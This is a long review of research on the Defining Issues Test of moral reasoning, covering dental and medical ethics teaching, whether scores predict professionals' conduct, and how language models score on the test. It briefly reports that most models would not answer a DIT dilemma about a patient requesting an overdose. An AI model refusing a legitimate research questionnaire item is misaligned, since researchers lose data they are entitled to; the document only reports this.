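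The 0.35 benchmark suits short courses better than a four-year degree. The programmes in the meta-analysis lasted between a few hours and a year. People don't develop much in that time without ethics teaching, but over four years they may. College students gain about 0.80 with no special ethics teaching, so a dental class could also pass 0.35 without any. But dental students have usually been to college already, so their scores might have stopped rising.

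Better evidence that the teaching raised scores came from cuts to the course. In 2000, and again from 2003 to 2007, the school drastically changed the third- and fourth-year teaching and gave it less time. The affected students graduated with about the same DIT scores as new students, and some scored lower than when they arrived. If the earlier gains had come from growing older or from dental training in general, these students should have made them too.

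This is quite persuasive, though other things changed too. Later classes started with lower scores, and more of their reasoning was about personal interest. Students also rated the reduced course as less valuable, so they may well have put less effort into the test at the end, which would lower their scores even if they had learned just as much.

Bebeau (2002), in *The defining issues test and the four component model*, reviewed studies of professional education and concluded that moral judgment reaches a plateau in professional school "unless an ethics intervention is present". Minnesota's results fit this conclusion, as do those from Texas A&M, where medical students' scores rose after a required ethics course. But neither school had a comparison group, so trials with one are needed to show that teaching ends the plateau.

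### A test of judgment about dentistry

Bebeau suspected that the plateau was partly a measurement problem. A dental student might learn a great deal about when a patient has really consented to treatment and still rank the items about famine and student protests the same way. In *"Intermediate" Concepts and the Connection to Moral Education* (1999), Bebeau and Thoma recommended that professions have their own tests, called intermediate concept measures (ICMs). Intermediate concepts, such as informed consent, confidentiality and a profession's duty to monitor its own members, are more specific than a principle like justice but less specific than a rule in a code of conduct.

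The dental ICM has five stories. One might be about a dentist who finds that a colleague has done poor work on a patient's tooth. The student rates a list of possible actions, such as telling the patient, speaking to the colleague first or keeping quiet, then picks the three best and the two worst. The student does the same with a list of reasons. Experienced dentists with training in ethics have already sorted the actions and reasons into acceptable and unacceptable. The total score reflects how often the student's best and worst choices agree with theirs.

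Unlike the DIT, the ICM has right answers about what to do. A student who chose to keep quiet, for an impressive reason about professional solidarity, could do well on the DIT but badly on the ICM. Bebeau reports that practising professionals quite often pick as worst an option that the experts consider best.

Roughly as one would hope, college freshmen score lower on the test than new dental students, who score lower than final-year students, and scores rise after ethics teaching. The test's internal consistency is in the .70s and low .80s, about the same as the DIT's. Scores on the two tests are moderately correlated, which suggests that the tests measure related but different things.

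Among 730 final-year students who took both the DIT and the ICM, those who firmly preferred principles on the DIT had the highest ICM scores. The biggest gap was at the bottom, where the 83 students for whom personal interest was still prominent scored much worse than everyone else. Students who firmly preferred rules did better than those partway between rules and principles, although the second group ranks as more advanced on the DIT. For everyday dental ethics, it therefore seems to matter more that students have left self-interest behind than that they have moved beyond rules. If respect for rules has replaced a student's self-interest, the student may have improved in the way that matters most to patients, even if their P score stays flat.

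Some of this pattern could arise because careful students would tend to do well on both tests. The ICM also measures agreement with a panel of dentists, so if the profession has a blind spot about, for example, the cost of treatment, a student who shares it will score well.

### What has raised scores elsewhere?

Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma found modest average gains from group discussion of moral dilemmas and from courses designed to promote psychological development. Programmes lasting about 3 to 12 weeks worked best. Every age group gained, but adults aged 24 and over gained more than younger people. That is encouraging for professional schools, whose students are often in their twenties.

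Discussion might work because students hear arguments slightly more advanced than their own from people they consider equals, and have to answer objections. *The effect of teaching medical ethics on medical students' moral reasoning* (1989), by Donnie Self's group at Texas A&M, compared case discussion with lectures. Moral reasoning scores rose with both methods, and the discussion group finished with higher scores. But the comparison didn't adjust for the groups' starting scores, so it is weak evidence that discussion is better. A second study, *Evaluation of teaching medical ethics by an assessment of moral reasoning* (1992), found that students who took an ethics course gained significantly more than a control group that didn't. This is better evidence than the Minnesota figures that teaching itself can raise scores.

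In *The Amount of Small-Group Case-Study Discussion Needed to Improve Moral Reasoning Skills* (1998), Self and colleagues then used DIT results from eight Texas A&M classes to study how much discussion students need. Juujärvi and Myyry's *Online dilemma discussions as a method of enhancing moral reasoning* (2022) cites that paper for a figure of more than 20 hours, and also cites 12 hours for Minnesota's dental students and more than 30 for divinity students. These figures come from different courses with different teachers, so schools can't use them to set a required number of hours. They suggest, though, that four hours in the first year, as at Adelaide, is unlikely to improve moral reasoning much.

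Juujärvi and Myyry ran a trial in Finland with 87 graduate students, whose average age was in the late thirties. Two successive classes of nurses and social workers took an ethics course with 24 hours in the classroom and ten weeks of online discussion, in groups of four or five, about dilemmas from their own jobs. Two other groups, one of business students and one of health and social care students, took no ethics course. Everyone took a three-story version of the DIT-2 at the start and again about three months later.

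| Group | Students | Change in P score | Change in N2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ethics class | 22 | −2.0 | −1.7 |
| Second ethics class | 23 | +6.7 | +8.0 |
| Business students, no ethics course | 18 | −9.6 | −6.8 |
| Health and social care students, no ethics course | 24 | −1.3 | −0.2 |

The first class didn't improve. The researchers suspected that students in some of its discussion groups had all reasoned alike and confirmed one another's views. For the second class, they used the first test to group high and low scorers together, and the N2 score rose significantly. The P score also rose, but not significantly (p = 0.084).

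Mixing the groups may have helped, but it wasn't the only difference. The teacher, who was also one of the researchers, had another year's practice and, according to the paper, was highly motivated to do better after the first result. The comparison is also weak. The second class differed significantly only from the business students, whose scores had dropped sharply, and only 32 per cent of the business students invited had taken both tests. It did not gain significantly more than the health and social care students who took no ethics course. The average P score for the two ethics classes combined rose by about 2.5 points. This change was 3.7 points better than that of the health and social care comparison group, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

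Students who posted more messages didn't improve noticeably more. This is weak evidence that discussion itself doesn't raise scores, though students can also learn by reading other people's arguments.

Together, the trials make it likely that a good course raises DIT scores by a few points on average. They provide much less evidence about which part of the course causes the increase.

### Do the gains last?

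Most trials test students at the end of the course but not later. The Finnish students took their second test within about two weeks of finishing, so nobody knows whether the second class kept its gains.

In the longest follow-up that Bebeau describes, Marcia Mentkowski and colleagues followed students at Alverno College in Wisconsin from the start of college until five years after graduation. The students' moral reasoning improved at college and stayed at the higher level. But Alverno organises its whole degree around eight abilities, including making decisions about values, and assesses students on them throughout. The study shows that gains made over several years of college can last, but it doesn't show that a ten-week course has lasting effects.

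The best evidence for a short course is that the Texas A&M students kept their early gain until they graduated. But at Minnesota, the classes that lost much of their third- and fourth-year ethics teaching still had early lessons, and at graduation they scored no higher than new students. They may have made early gains that faded without later practice, or they may never have gained at all. We can't tell which, because the school tested students only at the beginning and end.

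### Better judgment, or practice at the test?

An ethics course teaches people to recognise the kinds of argument that earn points on the DIT. Ethics teachers draw on the same tradition as the philosophers used to mark the top of its scale. The Finnish course covered Kant, utilitarianism and theories of social justice, which Juujärvi and Myyry expected to help because such theories fit the postconventional schema. A student who has spent a term on them will more easily understand a tersely worded DIT question about the basis of cooperation.

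If students fail to fake high scores because they don't know which items count as principled, an ethics course could teach them which ones do. Minnesota also gave students personal feedback on their results, so when they retook the test they had some idea of what their teachers valued, and their answers weren't anonymous. Meade and colleagues list repeated DIT-2 testing among the methods that have raised students' scores. If retaking the test can raise scores by itself, some of the gain after any course probably comes from practice.

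There is some evidence of wider learning. Minnesota's students improved on the dental ICM, which uses different stories from the DIT and asks about actions. Their scores on a questionnaire about how much responsibility dentists have to other people also changed, by more than one standard deviation for women and exactly one for men, which is much more than most courses change DIT scores. But the curriculum taught these things directly, so students could easily have agreed on the questionnaire with what they had been taught for four years.

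Learning to recognise a good argument is useful in itself, because a dentist who has never heard the case for letting patients refuse treatment is less likely to think of it when a patient refuses. But knowing the argument may not lead the dentist to act on it. Di You, a doctoral student at Minnesota, compared 120 students' results on measures of all four of Rest's components and found correlations between .004 and .26. Students who were better at judging dilemmas were therefore not much more likely than others to be good at noticing them or at carrying out a plan.

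A fairer trial would give students an unfamiliar case a year after the course, ask them to answer in their own words, and have the answers marked by someone who didn't know which students had taken the course. Minnesota's eight written cases come closest, because students had to write what they would tell a patient or colleague. But the course director marked the answers, students could revise them after reading the comments, and Bebeau acknowledges that nobody has established how the marks relate to students' later competence in practice.

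## Do professionals with higher scores behave better?

Dental schools teach ethics in the hope that graduates will treat their patients better, and people who use the DIT usually assume that a higher score makes this more likely. Hren and colleagues, for example, cite links with many "prosocial" behaviours and with desirable professional decisions as reasons to trust the test. There is evidence for such links, but they are weak, and most studies of professionals are small or hard to interpret.

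### How strong is the link in general?

*Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (Blasi, 1980) reviewed research comparing moral reasoning with delinquency, honesty, altruism, conformity and other real-life behaviour. Overall, the studies supported a link, though with different qualifications in each area. In 10 of 15 studies of delinquency, young offenders reasoned at a lower stage than other people their age. But young offenders also tend to have had less schooling, which would lower their scores anyway.

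In *Moral Reasoning and Personal Behavior*, Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo (2015) updated Blasi's collection to 151 studies spanning 71 years. Moral development correlated at a little over .20 with altruism, resistance to conformity and real-life conduct, and less strongly with honesty. The weaker result for honesty matters for the professions because much professional misconduct consists of falsifying bills and records.

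With a correlation of .20, differences in moral reasoning account for 4 per cent of the variation in behaviour. If we split people into a top and bottom half for moral reasoning, and again for behaviour, about 56 in every 100 people in the top half for reasoning would be in the better-behaved half, compared with 44 in every 100 in the bottom half.

People's attitudes predict their behavior better than their DIT scores do. *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, Kraus's review of 88 studies, found an average correlation of .38 between attitudes and later behavior, which means attitudes accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in behavior. Predicting behavior from DIT scores is harder because two doctors with P scores of 60 could disagree about whether to report a colleague.

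The true correlation may be stronger than .20, because a single act is a poor guide to how someone usually behaves. If one observed act has a reliability of .4 and the moral reasoning test has a reliability of .78, the same as the DIT, an observed correlation of .20 implies an underlying one of about .36. The higher figure is relevant to theories of moral development, but it doesn't help a medical school that has to go by the actual scores.

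Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo's figures don't establish their conclusion that promoting moral reasoning is "a sound strategy" against immorality. People who reason well about dilemmas may also be more intelligent, better educated or more conscientious, and any of these could improve their conduct. If these traits explain the better conduct, teaching people to reason better would raise their scores without changing how they behave.

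### Supervisors' ratings of young doctors

Early research on doctors was promising. *Moral Judgment as a Predictor of Clinical Performance* (Sheehan, 1979) studied 350 residents at seven institutions over four years. The residents took Kohlberg's interview and the DIT, and senior doctors rated their clinical work. Ratings and moral reasoning were highly correlated among the paediatricians, but none of the correlations was statistically significant among the much smaller groups in internal and family medicine.

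In a version published the next year, Sheehan, Daniel Candee and others reported that residents with high moral reasoning were hardly ever rated as poor performers, and that those with the lowest moral reasoning rarely got the best ratings.

Supervisors' ratings are a doubtful measure of conduct. A supervisor sees a resident for only part of the day. Explaining decisions clearly may impress the supervisor, and it also helps in a moral judgment interview. American and foreign residents also differed significantly. If some foreign residents struggled with English, they could have done worse both in the interview and on the ward, which would create a correlation unrelated to moral reasoning. Sheehan acknowledged problems with the sampling and the ratings, and called the evidence indirect.

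A later study, *Resident Selection* (Hofkosh, 2015), compared the DIT scores of 59 paediatric residents at the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh with their ratings in six areas, including patient care, communication and professionalism. It found no association between the scores and any of the ratings.

With only 59 people, the study had about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant result if the true correlation was .20, so it can't rule out a weak link. It would almost certainly have detected a correlation of .50. The ratings may also have been measuring something else. Third-year residents got higher ratings than their juniors in every area, although their DIT scores were no different, and exam results and other admission criteria predicted little except ratings of medical knowledge.

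The early findings led some people to suggest using the DIT to choose doctors. *Should moral reasoning serve as a criterion for student and resident selection?* (2000) supported developing a test for this purpose, provided that more research confirmed the link with performance. Later research hasn't convincingly confirmed it. Among the 596 new students in Illinois, Yingling and colleagues found that P scores correlated at .07 with admission interviewers' ratings, which covered professionalism and motivation, and at .06 with a test of how applicants would handle difficult situations. All these students had already been admitted, which narrows the range of scores and probably weakens the correlations, and neither measure is a record of conduct. But if the correlation with behaviour is about .20, a school that rejected the lower-scoring half of its applicants would reject 44 of every 100 applicants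 in the better-behaved half and admit 44 of every 100 in the worse-behaved half.

### Malpractice claims

Malpractice claims seem to be a more objective measure because they come from patients, not colleagues. In a pilot study, *Moral Reasoning and Malpractice* (1996), DeWitt Baldwin and colleagues gave a moral reasoning test to orthopaedic surgeons with different claims histories. Surgeons with few claims gave more principled answers than those with many, according to a summary by the medical news publisher Healio (2008).

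Surgeons' moral reasoning varies enough that it could affect how they behave. Baldwin and Bunch (2000), in *Moral reasoning, professionalism, and the teaching of ethics to orthopaedic surgeons*, tested 80 surgeons and found scores ranging from the level of junior high school pupils to that of moral philosophers. Measurement error explains some of that range, but probably not most of it.

Malpractice claims are a poor guide to who has done something wrong. A spinal surgeon risks worse outcomes than a doctor who treats sprains, and patients are more likely to sue a doctor who was rude to them. In *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (1991), Localio and colleagues reviewed more than 30,000 hospital records from New York and identified 280 patients whom negligent care had harmed. Only 8 of them had filed a claim. Most of the claims the researchers traced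 came from patients for whom reviewers found no negligent injury.

Being sued could also change how a surgeon answers the test. After two years of dealing with lawyers, a surgeon may well come to think that rules and procedures matter more. A pilot study that tests surgeons after the claims can't show whether their scores were different before them.

### Dentists in trouble with their licensing board

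Muriel Bebeau, who ran the Minnesota ethics course, also worked with dental professionals whom the state's dental board had disciplined. The board asked for a course for them in the late 1980s and referred 41 people between 1990 and 2005, commonly for insurance fraud, poor record-keeping or complaints about competence. The group includes few people whose cases involved addiction, mental illness or sexual misconduct, because the board sent them for other help first.

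Before any teaching, each person spent at least four hours on five tests, which together cover Rest's four components.

| Component | How Bebeau tested it | Results for the disciplined professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Spoken replies to recorded scenes from a dental practice | Significant improvement after the course |
| Judgment | The DIT and the dental ICM | Almost 14 points below Minnesota graduates on the DIT, more than 17 below on the ICM |
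| Motivation | An essay on the dentist's role, and a questionnaire about responsibility | An average of 3.8 out of 12 on the essay |
| Carrying the act through | What the person would say and do in difficult cases | Shortcomings that showed up especially in the replies to recorded scenes |

Bebeau reports that, besides having problems with judgment, many of them couldn't accurately describe what the profession expects of its members, such as the duty to keep watch on one another's work. Dentists whom colleagues admired could describe these expectations clearly, and by the end of their careers felt obliged to serve the community, which others might see as just a nice thing to do. But new dental students couldn't describe the expectations either, and they hadn't done anything wrong, so not knowing the expectations is a poor explanation of misconduct on its own.

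A 14-point gap on the DIT is large, about one standard deviation among the Illinois medical students. But the comparison group was recent Minnesota graduates, most of whom had just taken a four-year ethics course designed to raise these scores. The disciplined professionals were already in practice, and many had presumably trained before the course existed or in another state. They also took the tests with their licences at stake, and often while angry about being disciplined. A fair comparison would need undisciplined dentists of the same age and training.

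Only 2 of the 41 did well enough on all five tests to be excused from the course. On its own, this isn't strong evidence that misconduct comes from a missing component, because most people will do badly on at least one of five tests. If scoring below average on any one of five unrelated tests counted as a shortcoming, about 97 per cent of ordinary dentists would have one. Bebeau's standard was probably stricter, but nobody can say how unusual 39 out of 41 is without giving ordinary dentists the same assessment.

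The 38 people who finished the course improved on the tests of sensitivity, moral reasoning and professional role. They had to show progress to satisfy the board, so they had a strong reason to try harder the second time. More encouragingly, the board's leaders reported few repeat offences. But they had no comparison group, and most dentists who have nearly lost their licence will be careful afterwards.

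The same leaders thought dentists often break the rules knowing it is wrong. They mentioned dentists who know how to prevent infection but don't.

### Opinions about other people's misconduct

Meade and colleagues surveyed trainee orthodontists on whether the outcomes of ten real disciplinary cases were too harsh or too lenient. One dentist who had lied to a court about a pay dispute was barred from applying for registration for five years and ordered to pay $100,000 in costs. Just over half of the trainees thought this was harsh or very harsh. In another case, a man who had never been a registered dentist was treating people in a makeshift clinic at home, and every trainee thought the outcome was too lenient.

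The trainees' P scores were mostly unrelated to these views. The correlations for the ten cases ranged from −.27 to .31, and none was clearly different from zero. With 35 people, each correlation had a margin of error of at least about a third of a point either way, so moderate correlations could easily have gone undetected.

Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret, because these are opinions about punishment, and there's no obvious reason why someone who reasons well should want the liar barred for eight years instead of two. A trainee's view of the case is also weak evidence of whether they would lie in court themselves.

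### What past behaviour predicts

Bad behaviour at medical school is a more direct warning sign. In *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School*, Maxine Papadakis and colleagues (2005) compared 235 doctors whom American state medical boards had disciplined with 469 other graduates of the same three schools from about the same time. The disciplined doctors had three times the odds of having unprofessional behaviour on their student record. The link was strongest for severe irresponsibility, such as unreliable attendance or failing to follow up on patients. The odds of having that on their record were more than eight times higher, although few students had behaved that badly and the estimate is very uncertain.

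This design avoids the main weaknesses of the dental comparison. Both groups came from the same schools and years, and the schools had made their records long before anyone was disciplined. Papadakis and colleagues didn't give anyone the DIT, so their study can't directly compare DIT scores with school records as predictors. But the behavior that predicted discipline was often a failure to turn up and finish work, which has more to do with motivation and persistence than with weighing principles.

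Even so, most students with a bad record are not later disciplined by a board. If 1 in 100 doctors with a clean record were disciplined, tripling the odds would raise the figure to about 3 in 100 for those with a bad record. A school could reasonably use the record to decide which students to help, but it would be a poor reason to expel anyone over a minor lapse.

### Do ethics professors behave better?

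If skill in moral argument improves conduct, people who argue about morality for a living, such as the philosophers who scored at the top of the DIT scale, should behave better. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have spent years studying how ethics professors behave.

*The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014) surveyed 198 American ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. It asked about voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, giving to charity, donating blood and organs, eating meat and answering students' emails, among other things. Where possible, it also checked the answers, for instance by sending emails that appeared to come from students and seeing who replied. The ethicists did not behave clearly better than both other groups on any issue.

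The ethicists sometimes held stricter views. About 60 per cent said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of the other philosophers and 19 per cent of professors in other subjects. Yet their arguments seem to have changed their behaviour much less than their beliefs, since 37 per cent of them had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, against 33 per cent of the other philosophers and 45 per cent of the rest.

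This result is difficult to square with the idea that behaviour keeps improving as moral reasoning improves, though there are ways to defend moral reasoning. The comparison groups were professors too, and probably reason well above the average, so the study is little help in comparing people with P scores of 25 and 45. Answering emails promptly is also a fairly small part of morality. Finally, ethics may attract people who find it hard to behave well and want to know why they should, and they might have behaved worse without it.

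An experiment had a more hopeful result. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a video, and had one 50-minute discussion. The researchers then obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, and stayed at 52 per cent in the other group.

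So moral argument can change behaviour, at least for a while. But this was one argument about one habit, and students could easily act on it at their next meal. The video or the discussion leader may also have mattered more than the argument. A general improvement in moral reasoning, which the DIT is meant to detect, might not have the same effect.

### Why judgment and conduct come apart

In Rest's model, the correlations are weak because conduct also depends on sensitivity, motivation and the capacity to carry the act through.

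Medical students often fail at the other three. Yavari describes research by Philip Hébert in Toronto, who asked students to list the ethical issues in a short clinical case. First-year students found an average of 2.35, second-years 3.13 and third-years 2.46, and in a follow-up the fourth-years found the fewest. A student who doesn't notice that a patient hasn't really consented won't start weighing principles. Students at every stage missed issues, though the decline is uncertain because classes differ and students in their final years may have been more rushed.

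In other cases people know what is right but don't do it. In Feudtner's survey of students on the wards, 58 per cent said they had done something they believed was unethical. Yavari also cites a Scottish study by Roff and Preece in which about a quarter of medical students admitted writing that a patient's nervous system was normal when they hadn't examined it. Students don't need a theory of justice to see that this is wrong. They were probably tired, or behind, or had seen other people do it.

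The explanation also fits the size of the correlations. The other components don't predict behaviour much better than judgment does. How central morality is to someone's self-image, a common measure of moral motivation, correlates with conduct at about .22. If all four components were unrelated to one another, as they nearly were among Di You's dental students, and each correlated with conduct at .20, together they would explain 16 per cent of the variation, four times as much as judgment alone. Most of the variation would still be due to circumstances and chance.

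### Is good judgment necessary?

Defenders of the DIT often say that good judgment is necessary for good behaviour but not sufficient. Bebeau makes the same claim about professional identity. Defenders can then explain away much of the evidence against the test by saying that a high scorer who commits fraud lacked motivation, or that one who keeps quiet lacked courage. If researchers identify the missing component only after someone has misbehaved, no such case can count against the theory.

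If moral judgment is necessary for good conduct, low scorers should hardly ever behave very well, though high scorers might behave well or badly. In Sheehan and Candee's study of residents, those with the lowest moral reasoning rarely got the best ratings, which seems to fit. But the study also found that the best reasoners were rarely rated as poor. An ordinary correlation between reasoning and ratings would produce both results without either being necessary for the other.

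People can do the right thing without having thought about why, as when a child returns a lost wallet because a parent said so. Bebeau accepts this, but argues that people need good judgment to act well consistently, especially in difficult professional situations. That is plausible, but it means that most disciplinary records are the wrong place to look for the benefits of moral reasoning. For example, one dentist in the survey of orthodontists had made 1,915 insurance claims for procedures that never took place. Respect for rules, which earns no points towards a P score, would have been enough to prevent this.

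Perhaps people need only a modest level of judgment. Minnesota's dental ICM results suggested something like this, since the biggest gap was at the bottom. If most professionals are already above the necessary level, scores would hardly predict their conduct, which is mostly what researchers have found. The defence would still hold, but there would be little point in raising a dentist's P score from 40 to 50.

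A better test is whether scores predict conduct more strongly among people who have the other components. In *Describing and Testing a Moderator of the Moral Judgment and Action Relationship*, Thoma, Rest and Davison (1991) began to test this by using DIT answers to measure how closely people's decisions about the dilemmas followed from the considerations they ranked highest. Someone who ranks fairness first but decides on religious grounds would get a low value. When Thoma and colleagues reanalysed five older studies, moral reasoning predicted behaviour better among people whose decisions followed from their rankings.

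This supports the idea that people have to use their judgment for it to matter. It doesn't show whether they would notice a problem in real life or have the nerve to act. To test the whole defence, researchers would need to measure all four components in several hundred students and then follow their conduct for years, especially in hard cases where the rules don't settle what to do. If P scores still failed to predict conduct among students who were observant, committed and brave, it would be very hard to keep calling high scores necessary. None of the studies of professionals described here measured all four components before the conduct took place.

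## How do language models score on the same tests?

Researchers began giving the DIT to language models in 2023. The best model of that year scored about as high as the graduate students in the old norms, and several newer ones have scored higher. But a model's score depends a good deal on how researchers present the questions, and "graduate-student level" can mean very different scores depending on which graduate students are used for comparison.

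### How a model takes the test

A language model writes a continuation of a piece of text called a prompt. To give it the DIT, a researcher puts a dilemma and its twelve items into a prompt and asks for the same decision, ratings and rankings that a person would give on paper. The researcher or a program then finds the four top-ranked item numbers in the model's text reply and calculates the P score in the usual way.

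Unlike a person, a model can take the test hundreds of times with no memory of earlier attempts, as long as each attempt starts a new conversation. Repeating the test is useful because answers can change for reasons unrelated to the dilemma. Models may pick some items more often because of where they appear in a list, and they usually choose each word with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and setting it to zero removes almost all of it.

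Tanmay and colleagues set the temperature to zero and made 48 versions of each dilemma. The versions combined eight of the roughly 479 million possible orders of the twelve items with all six orders of the three possible decisions (act, don't act, can't decide). The 48 replies show how consistent a model's answers are across versions, but they are more like one person answering 48 times than like 48 respondents.

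The results for GPT-3, the oldest model tested, show why shuffling the items matters. GPT-3 couldn't follow the full prompt, so the researchers dropped the ratings and asked only for a decision and the top four items. It still often chose the items in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, whatever they were about. With a single order, its score would have depended on which items were in those positions, and could have been high. Over the shuffled versions, GPT-3 averaged 29.84, almost the same as the random baseline of 30.56. The usual check for careless people couldn't have caught this because it compares ratings with rankings, and GPT-3 gave no ratings.

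### The 2023 scores

Tanmay and colleagues tested seven models on nine dilemmas, five of them from DIT-1. They left out DIT-1's sixth dilemma, about a doctor and a suffering patient who wants an overdose, because most of the models wouldn't answer it, presumably due to their makers' content filters.

They wrote the other four dilemmas themselves, to cover more cultures and to use stories that could not have been in any model's training data. In one, a scientist who did most of the work on a paper considers letting a friend be first author. In another, a software engineer has to choose between attending a best friend's wedding and fixing a bug that threatens customers' privacy. In the third, a teacher who eats meat can rent a house in a strictly vegetarian neighbourhood only by keeping their diet secret. In the last, a rich country can either share its inventions with a poor neighbour or profit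 from them.

GPT-4 had the highest average, 55.68. Google's PaLM-2 gave no answer to the escaped prisoner dilemma, so the fairest comparison of all seven models uses the other eight dilemmas.

| Model | Average P score on eight dilemmas |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.8 |
| ChatGPT, December 2022 | 56.4 |
| Llama2-Chat | 52.9 |
| PaLM-2 | 52.2 |
| ChatGPT, July 2023 | 51.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 | 31.2 |

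The models' scores varied widely from story to story, so leaving out one story raised GPT-4's average by three points. GPT-4 scored 87.1 out of a possible 90 on the school newspaper story but only 30.7 on the prisoner story, where the models mostly ranked law-and-order considerations highest. In another story, about whether to hire a member of a minority when the community is prejudiced, all the models favoured hiring but lost points because they ranked personal interest items highly, even though most people would now consider their decision obviously right.

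The four new dilemmas are a problem for any comparison with people, because the human norms come from the official stories and nobody knows what people would score on the new ones. The researchers drafted them in a reasonable way. Each of the four wrote one dilemma, and all of them independently assigned Kohlberg stages to its items. They discussed disagreements and rewrote items they couldn't agree on.

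The same team's follow-up, *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), lists three models' English scores for each dilemma, so readers can average the scores for the official and new dilemmas separately.

| | All nine dilemmas | Five from DIT-1 | Four new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.7 | 55.6 | 55.8 |
| Llama2-Chat | 48.9 | 38.4 | 62.0 |
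| ChatGPT | 48.1 | 39.6 | 58.7 |
| Random baseline | 30.6 | 28.3 | 33.3 |

GPT-4's score doesn't depend on the new dilemmas, so it can still be compared with the old graduate norms. But Tanmay and colleagues also concluded that models such as ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat reason about as well as the average adult or college student, whose scores in the old norms are between 40 and 46. On the official stories, both models score slightly below that range. They scored about 20 points or more higher on the new stories, far more than the five-point difference in baselines can explain. Perhaps the principled items are easier to spot in stories written recently, in plainer language, by people with Kohlberg's stages in mind.

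### A short test of ChatGPT

In *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education*, Hyemin Han (2023) gave ChatGPT the behavioural DIT, a short form developed for experiments such as brain scans. It has three of the DIT-1 stories with eight questions about each, and every question offers three reasons, one from each schema. The P score is the percentage of the 24 questions for which the respondent picks the postconventional reason. ChatGPT picked it 11 times, for a score of 45.83. The median score of 1,596 undergraduates was 50, and ChatGPT's would have put it at their 40th percentile.

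ChatGPT's score of 45.83 on the short form can't be read as if it were a score on the full DIT. Random answers would average 33.3, and the undergraduates averaged 52.6, well above what college students usually score on the full test. Two more postconventional answers would have put ChatGPT above the median. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development, which owns the test, calls the short form's score "only a crude proxy" for the DIT-1 score in its guide, *Behavioral DIT (bDIT)*, and advises researchers not to use the short form when moral development is their main question.

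Han also tried to change one of ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT had answered that a woman should report an escaped prisoner who had since lived an exemplary life, and gave upholding the law as its reason. Han asked it to draw the moral lessons from Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, which psychologists treat as a model of postconventional reasoning, and then to reconsider the case in light of them. ChatGPT then said the woman should not report the man, citing rehabilitation, the good of the community, and the need to balance justice with mercy.

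This result isn't very surprising, since Han had asked the model to apply the letter. Emler's students also gave more postconventional answers when told whose point of view to take. But the result shows that earlier text in a conversation can change a model's answers, so researchers need to report exactly what came before the test.

### The same dilemmas in six languages

Khandelwal and colleagues gave the nine dilemmas to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat in five languages besides English. They translated the prompts with Google Translate, had native speakers check them, and translated the replies back into English before scoring. They dropped Arabic because two of the models ran out of space before finishing their answers, and they didn't test Llama2-Chat in Hindi for a similar reason.

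| Language | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.7 | 48.1 | 48.9 |
| Spanish | 54.1 | 51.2 | 40.7 |
| Russian | 53.3 | 42.3 | 40.6 |
| Chinese | 49.4 | 45.3 | 36.2 |
| Swahili | 47.4 | 39.1 | 30.3 |
| Hindi | 42.4 | 25.6 | Not tested |

ChatGPT scored slightly below random in Hindi, averaging 28.8 over the eight dilemmas with results, against a random baseline of 31.3 for the same dilemmas. The published average is lower because it counts a ninth dilemma, which had no result, as zero. Several of ChatGPT's scores for single dilemmas are round numbers such as 10 and 20, which suggests that the researchers could use only a few of the replies.

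The simplest explanation for the gaps is that the models process some languages poorly. Their training data contained much less Hindi and Swahili than English, and Llama2-Chat sometimes replied in English to prompts in Swahili or Chinese. A person who took the DIT in a language they hardly knew would also score poorly, but that would not mean their moral development had declined. Translation errors may also have lowered scores, because the DIT's items are short and sometimes oddly worded even in English.

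GPT-4's results are harder to explain. On the four new dilemmas, its average in every language was within five points of its English average. On the five DIT-1 dilemmas, its average was 6 points lower in Spanish than in English, 13 points lower in Swahili and 20 points lower in Hindi. The scores fell most on the story of Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug to save his wife. GPT-4 scored 64 on it in English, 34 in Chinese and 27 in Hindi.

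GPT-4's training data may have included a lot of English text about Heinz, since the story appears in many psychology textbooks, and this may have helped it less in other languages. Another possible explanation is that American items from the 1970s translate badly. Neither explanation fits Llama2-Chat well, because in Chinese it lost more points on the new dilemmas than on the old ones.

The decisions also varied with the language. GPT-4's were the most consistent across languages, but both GPT-4 and Llama2-Chat made decisions in Russian that differed most from their decisions in other languages. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up the values of the societies where people speak each language, since Russia's values are far from those of English-speaking countries in the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. But China's values are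 close to Russia's in that survey, and the models' decisions in Russian and Chinese were quite different. The researchers offer another hypothesis for this difference, but they didn't test it.

### Newer chatbots

*Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas*, a 2025 preprint, reports DIT-2 results for seven chatbots. The chatbots also took an intermediate concept measure (ICM) for school leaders, which compares a respondent's choices with those of experts in that profession. In *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, Han and Chua (2026) gave four chatbots the DIT-2 ten times each in the last week of August 2025.

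| Chatbot | P score | N2 score | ICM for school leaders | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 18 | 36.2 | 0.32 | *Exploring Large Language Models' Responses to Moral Reasoning Dilemmas* |
| ChatGPT-4 | 44 | 46.5 | 0.78 | the same |
| ChatGPT-4o | 44 | 55.1 | 0.78 | the same |
| Grok | 48 | 48.0 | 0.61 | the same |
| Gemini | 58 | 52.1 | 0.86 | the same |
| Gemini Advanced | 64 | 60.3 | 0.90 | the same |
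| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72 | 71.1 | 0.86 | the same |
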